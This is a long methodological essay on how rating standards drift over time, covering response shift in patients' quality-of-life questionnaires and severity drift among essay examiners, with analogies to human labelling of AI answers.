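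Anota and colleagues also noticed that patients with a high quality of life tended to re-rate it slightly lower, and those with a low quality of life slightly higher. This could be recalibration, but random inconsistency has the same effect, because a more ordinary score usually follows an unusually high or low one.

Even if patients remember their earlier health perfectly, the adjustment works only if they judge the past and the present by the same standard. The interview study *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (2015) examined the thinking behind patients' answers to then-test questions and concluded that the then-test replaces one source of bias with another.

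In a trial that compares treatments, researchers can often do without a then-test. Marmura and colleagues recommend comparing the groups' follow-up scores, adjusted for their starting scores, instead of measuring how much each patient changed. If everyone's standard has shifted by the same amount, the shift cancels out, as a rater's severity does when they compare two answers. But treatments can affect standards differently. McPhail and Haines imagine an operation for rheumatic pain with a long and very painful recovery. Afterwards, patients might rate their rheumatic pain lower because they had felt something worse, so the operation would seem to work even if it had relieved none of that pain.

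### Error or adaptation?

In 2010 Ubel, Peeters and Smith proposed that researchers give up the term "response shift", because it covered both measurement errors and real changes in people's lives. If a patient rates unchanged back pain lower after experiencing renal colic, the lower score is a measurement error. But someone who comes to care more about friendships after a disabling accident may be living a better life than they were just after it, and subtracting that change as bias would then remove a real improvement.

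In *An opportunity to refine our understanding of “response shift”*, Reeve (2010) replied that there was no advantage in abandoning a well-known term that had already influenced how researchers measure quality of life over time. But Reeve welcomed the criticism as a chance to make the language more precise. The definition that Vanier and colleagues published in 2021 partly does this by excluding cases where adaptation improves what the questionnaire is meant to measure.

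Quality of life remains difficult to define because its meaning depends partly on people's values. If researchers define it by the weight a patient gave to each part of life before an accident, a higher score that results from new weights is a response shift. If they define it by the patient's present values, the same higher score is a real improvement. Either definition is reasonable, but researchers need to choose one to compare scores over time, and they can't determine from the scores which to use.

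A related disagreement is about appraisal, the thinking by which a person arrives at an answer. Rapkin and Schwartz divided it into four parts in 2004, as Vanier and colleagues explain. To answer a question about pain, a patient decides which experiences are relevant, picks out particular instances, compares them with a reference point and combines the results into one answer. The reference point might be the worst pain they have had, or what their doctor told them to expect. If the reference point changes, the patient has recalibrated. A change in which experiences count as relevant is reconceptualization, and a change in how the patient picks instances or combines the results is reprioritization.

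Vanier and colleagues define response shift as the discrepancy between the change in a patient's scores and the change in their health, and they treat changes in appraisal as one possible cause. In *What should progress in response-shift research look like?*, Rapkin and Schwartz (2021) object that appraisal is part of the definition. In their view, researchers can infer a response shift only if they measure a change in appraisal and it explains the discrepancy.

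The choice of definition affects what data researchers have to collect. Under Vanier and colleagues' definition, a statistical test on the questionnaire scores can provide evidence of response shift, although they accept that a discrepancy in the scores doesn't always mean that patients now understand the question differently. Under Rapkin and Schwartz's definition, scores are never enough, and someone has to ask patients how they reached their answers. Rapkin and Schwartz also object to calling response shift a bias, because they think doctors have no special standpoint from which to correct a patient's assessment of their own life.

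### What patients say about their answers

Interviews should help because they can reveal the reasoning behind a score. In *Response shifting*, Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies that used interviews or similar methods to investigate response shift. The researchers in all 14 inferred that it had occurred. Their agreement is less convincing because the review included only studies with response shift as a major focus, and their researchers were looking for it.

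Some individual accounts are convincing. Among 28 survivors of stem cell transplants, 15 described using a new standard, for example by calling their quality of life good considering what they had been through. Sixteen said that different things now mattered to them. Work, money and a tidy home had become less important, and family and friends more important. One patient in a lung cancer study said, "I already told you that I would change my standards."

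In two of the studies, researchers asked patients specifically about their then-test answers. One examined fatigue in people with cancer. Of the 65 patients with usable interviews, 51 gave no evidence of response shift. The other 14 had re-evaluated their earlier fatigue. Eleven described some of their new answers as more favourable than the old ones, and six described some as less favourable, including three who did both. Opposing shifts like these could largely cancel out in an average.

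The other study followed 521 people with HIV/AIDS. For 247 of them, the original and retrospective ratings of quality of life differed by more than one point out of ten. When interviewers asked why, some people said their standard had changed, but others mentioned better or worse health, treatment or taking better care of themselves. Nobody whose ratings were within a point described recalibration. A large gap on the then-test may therefore be a useful sign of recalibration, but it does not prove that recalibration occurred.

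A study of cancer patients receiving radiotherapy used Rapkin and Schwartz's four parts of appraisal to compare the reasoning behind patients' answers before and after treatment. Patients had changed their reference point in 44% of 342 pairs of answers to the same question. Many had first compared themselves with their life before cancer, but some later used other patients or the first weeks of radiotherapy instead. Their understanding of what the question covered had changed in 57% of the pairs that the researchers could assess. These figures are high, but people in stable health may also think about a question differently from week to week, and the review gives no comparable rate for them.

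Researchers in 10 of the 14 studies raised other possible explanations, including poor recall, a wish to make a good impression and difficulty putting experiences into words. Schick-Makaroff and colleagues found that none of these ruled out response shift. They also found the three kinds of change hard to tell apart, especially reprioritization and reconceptualization, which often occurred together.

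### What a stored answer makes possible

The nearest thing to an anchor item in health research is an anchoring vignette, a short written description of an imaginary person's health that everyone rates. In *Assessment of quality of life in cancer patients using anchoring vignettes* (2025), cancer patients rated a person with mainly physical problems as healthier than members of the public did. Both groups read the same description, so they must have judged it differently. But the study didn't follow the same people over time, so it can't show that illness changed anyone's standard.

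One study in the 2026 review asked people to rate vignettes more than once. Their ratings fluctuated with no clear direction, and asking them to think aloud didn't reveal why. Even stable ratings wouldn't show that patients judge their own health by a constant standard, since they may judge a stranger's health by a different one.

Raters can reread a stored AI answer that they scored before, so they don't have to remember it or judge a substitute. Such an anchor works best if they have forgotten their earlier score, whereas a then-test depends on patients accurately remembering their earlier state.

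This advantage applies to judgments of the text itself. But when users rate how much a chatbot has helped them over the past month, they are judging part of their own lives, as patients do. The developer can store the conversations but not the deadline the user was facing or how little they knew when they asked. A user who re-reads the conversations a year later will have to remember those things, so the new rating will have the same weaknesses as a then-test.

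## Cancer patients' questionnaires and the separation of three kinds of change

In 2005 the methodologist Frans Oort proposed a statistical method that, unlike the then-test, doesn't depend on patients' memory of their earlier health. Patients fill in the same questionnaire twice, and researchers check whether the answers to different questions are still related in the same way. For example, if a group's scores for nausea and fatigue get much worse while its pain scores hardly move, the patients may have started to judge pain differently. Oort's method uses structural equation modelling. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers note in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (2021) that this has become the most common statistical approach to response shift.

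### Inferring a quality that nobody can observe

The method starts from a factor model, which treats a person's answers as signs of something that nobody can measure directly. Suppose that cancer patients rate their nausea, pain and fatigue, with higher scores meaning better health. Patients who score well on one question tend to score well on the others. A factor model explains this by a hidden quality, or factor, that affects all three answers. Here, the factor is physical health, and the three questions are its indicators. For each indicator,

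score = intercept + loading × hidden quality + error

The hidden quality has no natural unit, so researchers can set its average on the first occasion to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The intercept is then the expected score for a patient of average health, and the loading is how many points the score rises for each unit of the hidden quality. With an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5, a patient one unit above average has an expected score of 3.5. The error contains random inconsistency and anything that affects only this question.

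Researchers can't observe the hidden quality, but they can work out the loadings from the covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of scores varies together. In this model, the covariance of two indicators equals the product of their loadings. Suppose the covariance is 0.40 for pain and nausea, 0.32 for pain and fatigue, and 0.20 for nausea and fatigue. The only positive loadings that give all three products are 0.8 for pain, 0.5 for nausea and 0.4 for fatigue.

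### Which parameter stands for which shift

Oort's method is to fit this model to both occasions and look for parameters that have changed. The examples in the table are based on those from Verdam and colleagues.

| What changes | Kind of shift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An intercept | Recalibration | Patients get used to nausea and report less of it at the same level of physical health |
| An error variance | Recalibration that differs between people or between parts of the scale | Some patients become stricter about pain and others more lenient |
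| The size of a loading | Reprioritization | Anxiety becomes a stronger indicator of mental health |
| Which loadings are zero | Reconceptualization | Answers about relations at work begin to reflect physical health too |

In their 2021 guide, Verdam and colleagues leave out error variances, because the errors average zero and so don't affect a group's average score. That average is

average score = intercept + loading × average hidden quality

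This makes it possible to split a change in the average score into parts. Suppose that after treatment, average physical health falls from 0 to −0.5. For a question about social life, the intercept rises from 3.0 to 3.1 and the loading from 0.5 to 0.8. The average score was 3.0 and is now 3.1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 2.7. The fall of 0.3 points consists of

recalibration = 3.1 − 3.0 = +0.10

reprioritization = (0.8 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = −0.15

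true change = 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25

A loading is how closely a separate score follows the hidden quality behind it, whereas a weight in the earlier formula for raters' scores is how much a feature counts towards an overall judgment. A larger loading for anxiety may mean that patients now consider anxiety more important, or that it has become more closely tied to the rest of their mental health, with no change in how they judge it.

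### From a free model to an estimate of true change

Oort's procedure has four steps. Verdam and colleagues illustrate them with a questionnaire of nine questions, three each about physical, mental and social health.

Researchers first fit a model with these three factors to the data from both occasions, allowing every intercept and loading to differ between occasions. This model has to fit the data well because they compare all later models with it.

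Next, they require all nine intercepts and all nine loadings to be the same on both occasions, but let average health change. This tests measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing on every occasion. If the restricted model fits significantly worse than the free one, at least one intercept or loading has probably changed.

In the third step, researchers search for the parameters responsible. They free one intercept or loading at a time, keep the change that improves the fit most, and repeat until further changes make little difference. Finally, they use the resulting model to compare average health on the two occasions, which gives an estimate of true change that allows for the shifts they found.

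For example, suppose four indicators of physical health all have a loading of 1. Three fall by 0.5 points and the fourth, pain, falls by only 0.1. A simple average would put the decline in health at 0.4. If researchers free the intercept for pain, the model can fit all four results with a decline of 0.5 and a recalibration of 0.4 points in the pain scores.

However, the same scores would result if health had fallen by 0.1 and patients had become 0.4 points stricter about the other three questions. The search arrives at the first explanation because it changes one parameter instead of three. In *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (2021), a review of eleven methods, Sébille, Lix and colleagues state that structural equation modelling works only if most of the indicators have not shifted. If patients became half a point stricter about all four questions, every score would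 fall by half a point, and the model would show a decline in health. The method can therefore detect a change in how people judge one aspect relative to the others, but not a general change in strictness.

### Before and after cancer surgery

Oort and two colleagues applied the method in 2005 to 170 newly diagnosed cancer patients. *The Impact of Response Shift on the Assessment of Change*, a later analysis of the same data by Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, lists 29 patients with lung cancer, 43 with pancreatic, 46 with oesophageal and 52 with cervical. They all answered questions from a widely used health survey called the SF-36 and from a fatigue questionnaire, before surgery and three months after it. The answers produced nine scores for each patient.

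The researchers modelled the nine scores as indicators of three factors. Physical functioning, bodily pain and limitations in daily roles due to physical health indicated general physical health. Mental health and limitations due to emotional problems indicated general mental health. Social functioning indicated both of these factors. Vitality, fatigue and patients' view of their general health indicated the third factor, general fitness.

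The 2005 analysis found five shifts. Patients had recalibrated their answers about pain, vitality and physical limitations in daily roles. The importance of social functioning had changed (reprioritization), and so had what the general health score reflected (reconceptualization). After allowing for these shifts, the team concluded that patients' physical health and fitness had deteriorated and their mental health had improved.

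Allowing for recalibration changed the estimated decline in physical health from medium to large, so recalibration had, on balance, hidden part of the decline. By convention, a change of 0.5 standard deviations is medium and one of 0.8 is large. The team described the effects of the shifts on the observed scores as small, but even a small correction can move an estimate from medium to large.

In their later analysis, Verdam and colleagues list only four shifts, leaving out the recalibration of vitality. They did not consider changes in error variance, which may explain the omission, but a different choice during the search could also explain it. They found that the shifts had little impact on the assessment of change.

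Three months after an operation, some of these scores could also change for reasons unrelated to the patients' standards. Painkillers or a healing wound affect pain in particular, and recovery can keep people from their usual activities even if they otherwise feel well. The model would classify either effect as recalibration if it changed one score more than the others.

### What a changed parameter leaves open

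Sébille and colleagues illustrate this problem with a questionnaire in which one question asks about patients' most acute pain. At follow-up, the answers to this question improve although pain in general has stayed the same. Patients may have got used to acute pain, which would be recalibration. Or they may have taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain, in which case their answers are accurate. The intercept changes in both cases, so researchers need other information to choose between the explanations, such as medical records or interviews about how patients arrived at their answers.

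Sometimes the data don't determine which parameter changed. In the nine-question example, freeing the intercept for family relations might improve the fit exactly as much as freeing the intercept for friendships, and either change could make the other unnecessary. Verdam and colleagues advise researchers to free parameters in several different orders and see which shifts keep appearing. They accept that the final choice involves judgment, for instance about whether an illness is more likely to affect how patients rate their family or their friends.

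The results also apply to groups, not individuals. The method assumes that most people shift in the same direction on the same questions. If half the patients start rating the same pain a point higher and the other half a point lower, the intercept stays the same. The error variance increases, but this could also mean that patients have begun to answer less consistently.

Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues encountered several of these difficulties in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology* (2019). They tested measurement invariance in 206 Dutch psychiatric outpatients, most with depression or anxiety, who answered 37 questions about their symptoms before treatment and about 19 weeks later. They found reconceptualization in questions about mood and reprioritization in questions about physical and cognitive complaints, but no recalibration.

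After treatment, symptoms of the same kind also tended to vary together more closely. Patients may have learned in therapy to see poor sleep, for example, as part of their depression, which would be both a response shift and an intended effect of the treatment. Or the symptoms themselves may have become more closely linked, which could happen if some patients recovered from all of them and others from none.

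The results are also uncertain because the model didn't fit the data well. Carlier and colleagues regarded values above 0.95 as acceptable on an index where 1 is the best possible fit, but their model reached only 0.87 before treatment and 0.92 afterwards. If the questions don't measure the seven kinds of symptom that the model assumes, an apparent change in a loading may result from the wrong model.

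### How often studies find a shift

Most published studies that look for response shift find it. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, cite an earlier review of research up to 2016, in which 96 of 101 studies found a shift. Of these, 82 found recalibration, 20 found reprioritization and only four found reconceptualization.

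Ortega-Gómez, Vicente-Galindo and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies*, reviewed articles from 2010 to 2020 and found a lower rate, with 76 of 107 articles (71%) detecting a shift. Sawatzky and colleagues give this result as 91 studies, or 70.5%, but 91 is the number of times a method detected a shift, out of 129 uses, and some articles used more than one method. Oort's method detected a shift in 26 of 35 uses and the then-test in 32 of 41.

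The 2023 review also counted the individual shifts that each study could have found. A study of nine scores, for example, can test each one for recalibration. The proportions are very different when counted this way.

| Method | Studies | Studies finding a shift | Possible shifts examined | Shifts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then-test | 82 | 86.6% | 1,004 | 39.2% |
| Structural equation models | 44 | 79.5% | 3,139 | 7.7% |
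| All methods, including others | 150 | 86.7% | 4,868 | 16.3% |

A study that examines many possible shifts is likely to find one even if none exist. The studies using structural equation models examined about 71 each on average. If these were 71 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%. The actual risk should be lower, because researchers using Oort's method are supposed to search only if the overall test in the second step indicates a shift. Still, these studies found only 3.7% of the possible reprioritizations and reconceptualizations, so the fact that most studies report some shift is weak evidence of how common those two kinds are.

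Recalibration has more support. Across all methods, studies found it in 28% of the cases where they looked for it, and in 56% of the cases that concerned pain. One would expect recalibration to be common for pain, because patients who have had a serious illness or an operation often have a new worst pain to compare with.

Whether a study finds a response shift can depend on the method, even for the same patients. In a stroke study by Ahmed and colleagues, cited by Sawatzky and colleagues, the then-test indicated a shift and structural equation modelling did not. The then-test may have picked up memory errors. Or the patients may have changed their standard for most of the questions at once, which structural equation modelling would have missed.

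Selective publication probably raises the rates too, since a study that finds a shift is easier to present as a result than one that finds none. Ortega-Gómez and colleagues included only journal articles with "response shift" in the title, abstract or keywords, so they could have missed studies that tested for a shift, found none and mentioned it only in passing. Sawatzky and colleagues searched more widely and included dissertations, which should reduce the problem. However, they accepted each study's conclusion about whether a shift had occurred, without assessing how well the study had ruled out other explanations.

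### How large the shifts are

Typical response shifts are small. Sawatzky and colleagues found a median recalibration of 0.22 standard deviations with both the then-test and structural equation models. For reprioritization and reconceptualization, the median in structural equation models was 0.10 standard deviations. Individual results ranged from zero to large.

Even a small shift can matter because treatment effects are often small too. In the psychiatric study, patients' total distress score fell by 0.45 standard deviations, so a recalibration of 0.22 would be about half the size of that change.

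The medians are probably too high, however, because many studies reported a shift's size only when they had found one. The review could determine a size for 1,130 of the 4,868 possible shifts. Studies had detected a shift in 48% of these cases, but in only 7% of the rest. The selection was extreme for structural equation models, where sizes were available for 111 of the 3,139 possible shifts, and 95.5% of those 111 were detected shifts. The median of 0.22 therefore describes the recalibrations that these studies found, and the typical change in an intercept must be much closer to zero.

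Selection is a smaller problem for the then-test, since sizes were available for 929 of its 1,004 possible shifts. But the review recorded only the size of each shift, not its direction, so random differences couldn't cancel out. In a study of 50 patients whose standards hadn't changed, chance alone would typically produce a shift of about 0.1, which accounts for part of the median but not all. Opposite shifts within a group make its measured shift smaller, because they cancel out in the average.

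### What a labelling project would have to record

Oort's method requires several scores for each answer, on the same criteria in every period. A single preference or overall mark is not enough, because there would be nothing to compare it with. Within one period, three criteria are just enough to estimate the loadings of a single factor, and a fourth makes it possible to check whether the model fits. The data Wang and colleagues used, with five criterion scores for each answer, would qualify if annotators kept collecting it over time. But the five criteria may not all reflect one underlying quality. A longer answer isn't necessarily better, so verbosity might need its own factor.

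The wording of the criteria also has to stay the same. A project that revises its annotation questions, as Meta's social chatbot team did, could use only the questions it had kept.

The cancer patients were the same people on both occasions, but labellers usually see different answers in each period, often from a better language model. Once nearly all answers get the top mark for correctness, correctness marks can no longer rise with overall quality, so their loading falls. The statistical model would then indicate reprioritization even if labellers cared about correctness as much as before. Patients' questionnaires are less prone to this problem.

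Scoring anchor items again in each period avoids this and removes the method's main blind spot. If the model estimates that the hidden quality of these unchanged answers has fallen, labellers must have become stricter about most or all of the criteria. The separate intercepts then show whether labellers have become especially strict about any one criterion.

Another advantage of labelling projects is that one person may score hundreds of answers in each period, whereas a patient fills in one questionnaire. With enough scores, a project could fit the model to each labeller separately and find shifts that cancel out across the group.

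If labellers also give an overall score, the project can study reprioritization more directly. Some methods that Sébille and colleagues reviewed test whether the scores for separate areas of life predict a patient's overall quality of life differently over time. The project could likewise test whether correctness predicts the overall score more strongly in June than in January. This works best if labellers score the criteria independently of their overall judgment. If they first decide which answer they like and adjust the criterion scores to match, the results may reflect how they justify their judgments instead of how they make them.

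## Examiners marking essays over days and years

Examination boards can collect the kind of data that a labelling project would need to detect drift. One examiner marks hundreds of scripts, several examiners can mark the same script, and the board can store a script and have someone mark it again later. Boards need these checks because examiners often disagree. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes a 1961 study in which 53 readers graded 300 essays, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different grades.

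An exam board can correct for an examiner who is consistently strict. If the examiner's strictness changes during the marking, a student's grade depends partly on when the examiner marks the script.

### Separating a strict examiner from a weak essay

A low mark can mean that the student wrote badly, that the question was hard or that the examiner was strict. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates all three influences from the same set of marks. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) defines a facet as any part of an assessment that systematically affects the scores. In a common version of the model,

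ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − stepₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the essay gets mark k, so the left side is the log-odds of mark k against the mark just below it. The step term is larger for marks that are harder to reach, whoever the examiner is. All the terms share one scale, so one extra unit of severity lowers a student's marks as much as a one-unit drop in ability.

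The model can compare two examiners only if they mark some of the same scripts, or if each shares some scripts with a third examiner. Otherwise, low marks from one examiner could mean that the examiner is strict or that the students are weak.

### A separate severity for each week

In the basic model, each examiner's severity is constant. To test for drift, researchers estimate each examiner's severity separately for each period, such as a day or a week.

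Suppose an examiner marks essays from 1 to 5, and the four steps up the scale have values of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The student's ability is 1 and the task difficulty is 0. In the first week the examiner's severity is 0, so the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the second week the severity rises to 0.8.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's severity | 0 | 0.8 |
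| Log-odds of a 4 against a 3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Chance of the 4, if the mark is a 3 or a 4 | 62% | 43% |
| Average mark for an essay of this quality | 3.9 | 3.2 |

An equally good essay loses about 0.7 marks, on average, because the examiner reached it a week later.

Researchers have to infer severity from the marks alone. The same fall in the examiner's average could mean that the second week's essays were worse. But if colleagues with steady standards gave those essays their usual marks, the model's estimate of the examiner's severity rises. Chance could also explain the rise, but this is unlikely if each weekly severity estimate has a standard error of 0.2, because a rise of 0.8 is then nearly three times the standard error of the difference.

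A simpler version of the model has one severity term per period for the whole group, so it would not detect opposite and equal changes in two examiners' severity.

### Changes in accuracy and in the use of the scale

An examiner's accuracy or use of the scale can drift even if their overall severity stays the same. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time*, name three pairs of patterns. Primacy and recency are changes in severity, so that essays marked early get higher or lower marks than equally good essays marked late. Differential centrality and extremism are changes in how often a rater uses the middle or the ends of the scale. Practice and fatigue are changes in accuracy as raters gain experience or get tired.

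Researchers can miss the last two pairs if they look only at an examiner's average mark. Suppose an examiner gives a poor, an ordinary and an excellent essay marks of 1, 3 and 5 in the first week, then gives three essays of matching quality 2, 3 and 4 in the second. The average is 3 both times, but an excellent essay now gets one mark less and a poor essay gets one more. Researchers can use the model to detect this change if they also let the step terms differ between periods.

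Wolfe and colleagues tested their methods on simulated marks. The methods were useful for detecting primacy, recency and changes in how examiners used the scale, particularly when the effects were moderate or large. They had a better than 50% chance of detecting practice and fatigue only when the effects were very large. This is probably because a tired examiner's marks become more erratic without moving in one direction, and it takes many marks to show that errors have grown. According to Park, other researchers criticized the simulations as unrealistic because each contained only one pattern of drift.

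Real groups of raters can show more than one kind of drift. In the Advanced Placement (AP) programme, American school students take university-level examinations, and readers gather to grade the essays. One reader's account in Inside Higher Ed describes tables of six, each under a table leader. One leader expected this reader to grade 1,200 essay booklets in a week. Several times a day, the readers all graded the same practice essays and voted on the score by a show of hands.

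In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed ratings from the 2002 AP English Literature and Composition examination. Some readers' accuracy changed significantly as the scoring progressed, while others changed how they used the scale's categories. A board that tracked only the average grade each reader gave could have missed both changes.

Each AP essay normally gets only one rating, so readers' grades don't overlap. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) created an overlap with a set of benchmark essays. Highly experienced readers agreed on grades for these essays before the scoring began, and the other readers graded copies during the scoring. Their grades for the shared essays linked the grades they gave to all the others.

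### Does feedback reduce drift?

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to correct drift during scoring. They estimated raters' severity on the Golden State Examination, a Californian school test, in five successive periods. They gave the results to the table leaders, who interpreted them and reported to the raters.

The raters drifted towards the group's average severity. However, a planned comparison with a control condition failed, and Hoskens and Wilson believed contamination through the table leaders was the cause. For example, a leader who had learned from the feedback might also have guided the control raters differently.

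Park says the controlled test showed that the feedback didn't work, but the comparison was contaminated, so it can't show whether the feedback worked. The movement towards the average isn't good evidence that it did, because extreme estimates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway.

Park's review of other studies gives some reason for caution about feedback and training. Wilson and Case gave raters feedback based on their severity in half-day intervals, but significant drift remained, and the feedback helped some raters more than others. Lumley and McNamara followed raters of an English test over three occasions, with training at the first two, and found that large differences in severity persisted. Training does seem to have some effect, since another study found that trained raters were more reliable than untrained ones, whatever their previous experience. A board can therefore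 expect training to narrow the differences between raters, but it has to keep measuring them.

### Estimating drift from a few marks

Measuring severity every day leaves few marks for each estimate, so a stable examiner can seem to change from day to day. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reduces this problem by assuming that an examiner's severity today is probably close to yesterday's:

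severity today = severity yesterday + change

The change averages zero, and the model estimates its standard deviation, σ, separately for each rater. The larger a rater's σ, the more that rater tends to drift.

Suppose an examiner's severity was 0 on Monday and usually changes by about 0.2 a day. Tuesday's marks alone suggest a severity of 0.6, but they are so few that the standard error is 0.4. Weighting the two pieces of information by their precision gives

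estimate = 0.6 × 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.12

If Tuesday had many more marks and a standard error of only 0.1, the estimate would be 0.48. The assumption about yesterday therefore matters most when there are few marks.

Uto's simulations show the same effect. When every rater marked every essay, the model's typical error in estimating severity was 0.08 lower than that of a version that treated each period's severity as unrelated to the last. The difference was 0.09 with three raters per essay and 0.12 with two, on a scale where raters' initial severities have a standard deviation of 1. The simulations favour the model, however, because Uto generated the marks with the kind of gradual drift that the model assumes.

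Uto also had ten raters mark 134 Japanese students' essays over four days. Four drifted noticeably, and the other six were fairly stable. Uto told another five raters to mark in a particular way, such as becoming stricter each day, and the model recovered those patterns.

The results depend partly on how much drift researchers expect in advance. Uto's model underestimated real changes when its settings treated drift as very rare, and made stable raters seem to fluctuate when they allowed for a lot of it. The model could also smooth away part of a sudden change, such as one that follows an examiner's retraining.

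### From days to years

Drift can begin within days and continue for months. Park describes a study by Congdon and McQueen in which 16 raters marked the work of 8,285 primary school pupils, and individual raters' severity changed significantly over seven days. In another study, which lasted three months, some raters drifted even though the researchers had selected the group for its stability.

New raters may not improve steadily. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2022) followed 30 novices through a semester-long programme that certified them to mark an English placement test at an American university. The study measured their agreement, consistency and severity in four rounds, and found the same non-linear, three-stage pattern in all three groups of novices. Comparing only the first and last rounds could miss the changes in between.

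The effect on students' final results can be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes work by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, who analysed three consecutive rounds of a test used in several American states, from 2016 to 2018. They compared raters' scores with experts' scores for the same answers. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, and raters became slightly stricter about short answers in English. Raters also became slightly stricter on some essay traits and moderately more lenient on others.

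Altogether, the drift changed students' scores by less than one point on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out. A final score also combines many answers, so an error in one has a limited effect. A change of one mark on a single essay matters much more to anyone who uses that essay's mark by itself.

Corrections for severity can also go out of date. Park describes a study by Harik and colleagues that used earlier estimates of examiners' severity to adjust scores on a clinical skills examination. The adjustments worked for one or two months, but after five or six they were ineffective and could make the scores less accurate. For example, if an examiner was half a mark too strict in January but half a mark too lenient by June, adding the old half-mark correction would double the error.

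### Pre-marked scripts and second examiners

British exam boards that mark on screen mostly rely on seeds, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. *Exam marking* (2018), by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, explains that senior examiners choose the seeds after the exam but before the main marking starts. They agree on a "definitive" mark for each seed and a tolerance, which is how far another examiner's mark may differ from the definitive mark.

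Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, report that seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner sees. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds. If a mark falls outside the tolerance, the board may give the examiner guidance, retrain them or stop them from marking. In the study's data from four boards, examiners marked seeds about 11.8 million times.

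In 2015, about 95% of marks on physics seeds matched the definitive mark exactly, and the rest were split almost evenly between too strict and too lenient. But physics questions usually have fairly objective answers. Exact agreement fell sharply as the number of marks available for a question rose, so essays are harder to monitor.

Seeds can miss drift. If the tolerance is two marks, an examiner who becomes one mark stricter about every essay can pass every check. The board would notice only if it averaged the signed differences over many seeds. Rhead and colleagues also warn that some examiners may remember a seed's mark from earlier feedback, or may have helped to set it. If all the seeds for a ten-mark question are worth between 3 and 7, they don't show how an examiner marks the best and worst answers.

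Rhead and colleagues think the definitive mark may be wrong when most examiners agree on a different one. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* questions the assumption that the principal examiner judges better than a group of more junior markers.

Some boards also use double marking, especially for longer answers. Two examiners mark a random sample of answers without seeing each other's marks. Depending on the board, the student gets the senior examiner's mark or, if the two marks are close enough, the higher one. Double marking doesn't require a definitive mark and is less affected by memory, but it shows only whether the two examiners agree. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) notes that agreement statistics can't show how inaccurate raters are or in what way.

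### When all the examiners drift together

If two examiners would both give the same essay 14 marks in the first week and 12 in the third, double marking would not reveal the drop, because they agree each time. Group practice sessions like those at the AP readings may even help spread such a shift, because readers learn to match the group's current standard.

The many-facet Rasch model has the same weakness if each week's scripts are different. Adding 0.5 to every examiner's severity in the second week, and 0.5 to the ability of every student whose script they marked that week, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model can't distinguish stricter examiners from weaker students unless some scripts are marked in both weeks. Uto's experiment had this kind of overlap because each rater read the essays in a different random order, so one rater might mark an essay on the first day and another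 might mark it on the fourth.

Seeds can reveal a shared shift within one marking season because their definitive marks stay fixed. They are less useful between years because senior examiners choose new seeds and set new marks after each exam. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics*, in a later update to the work by Rhead and colleagues, reports that marking was about as consistent in 2017 as in 2013. But consistency here means agreement with senior examiners' marks, so this measure would not have changed if senior and junior examiners had become stricter together.

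Comparing marks given to the same performance at different times can reveal drift that ordinary marks hide. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) studied a practical examination for medical students at Keele University. Examiners watched recorded performances between live ones, and some saw a given recording early in their session while others saw it late. The recordings averaged 19.9 early and 18.6 late on a scale from 6 to 27, although the examination's scores as a whole did not trend downward. Perhaps the later live students performed better, which hid the examiners' growing strictness, or perhaps the examiners judged recordings differently from live students as the session went on.

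An exam board can compare standards across years by having current examiners mark old scripts again. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students, did this by mixing answers from earlier assessments into its scoring. *t statistics*, from NCES, the government agency responsible for NAEP, gives the rule for intervening. Supervisors divided the average difference between the old and new scores by its standard error. If the result was above 1.5 or below −1.5, scoring stopped until they had decided what to do, usually to discuss more answers or retrain the raters.

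This rule depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the shift. Suppose scores have risen by 0.05 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The result is 1 with 100 answers, so scoring continues, but 2 with 400 answers, so scoring stops. The threshold is also low enough that about 15% of large comparisons would raise a false alarm.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) use simulations in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* to show that the choice of old scripts can also create the appearance of drift. Suppose 80% of scripts deserve to pass, and examiners make the wrong decision 10% of the time in both years. A board re-marks 50 scripts that originally passed and 50 that originally failed. About 61 of the 100 now pass, up from 50, although the standard hasn't changed. This happens because many of the scripts that failed deserved to pass, and most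 of these pass on the second marking. If the board instead chose 74 passes and 26 failures, in proportion to the original results, about as many scripts would change from pass to fail as from fail to pass, and the total passing would stay at about 74.

Boards sometimes need equal numbers of scripts at each mark so that they have enough examples of the rare marks. Donoghue and Sgammato therefore recommend that, for scripts with the same first mark, the board compare the new marks with second marks that other examiners gave in the original year. Chance affects both sets of marks in the same way. In the simulations, this kept false alarms to about 2% on average, however the scripts were chosen. A developer who selects anchor items by their old scores would need a similar comparison.

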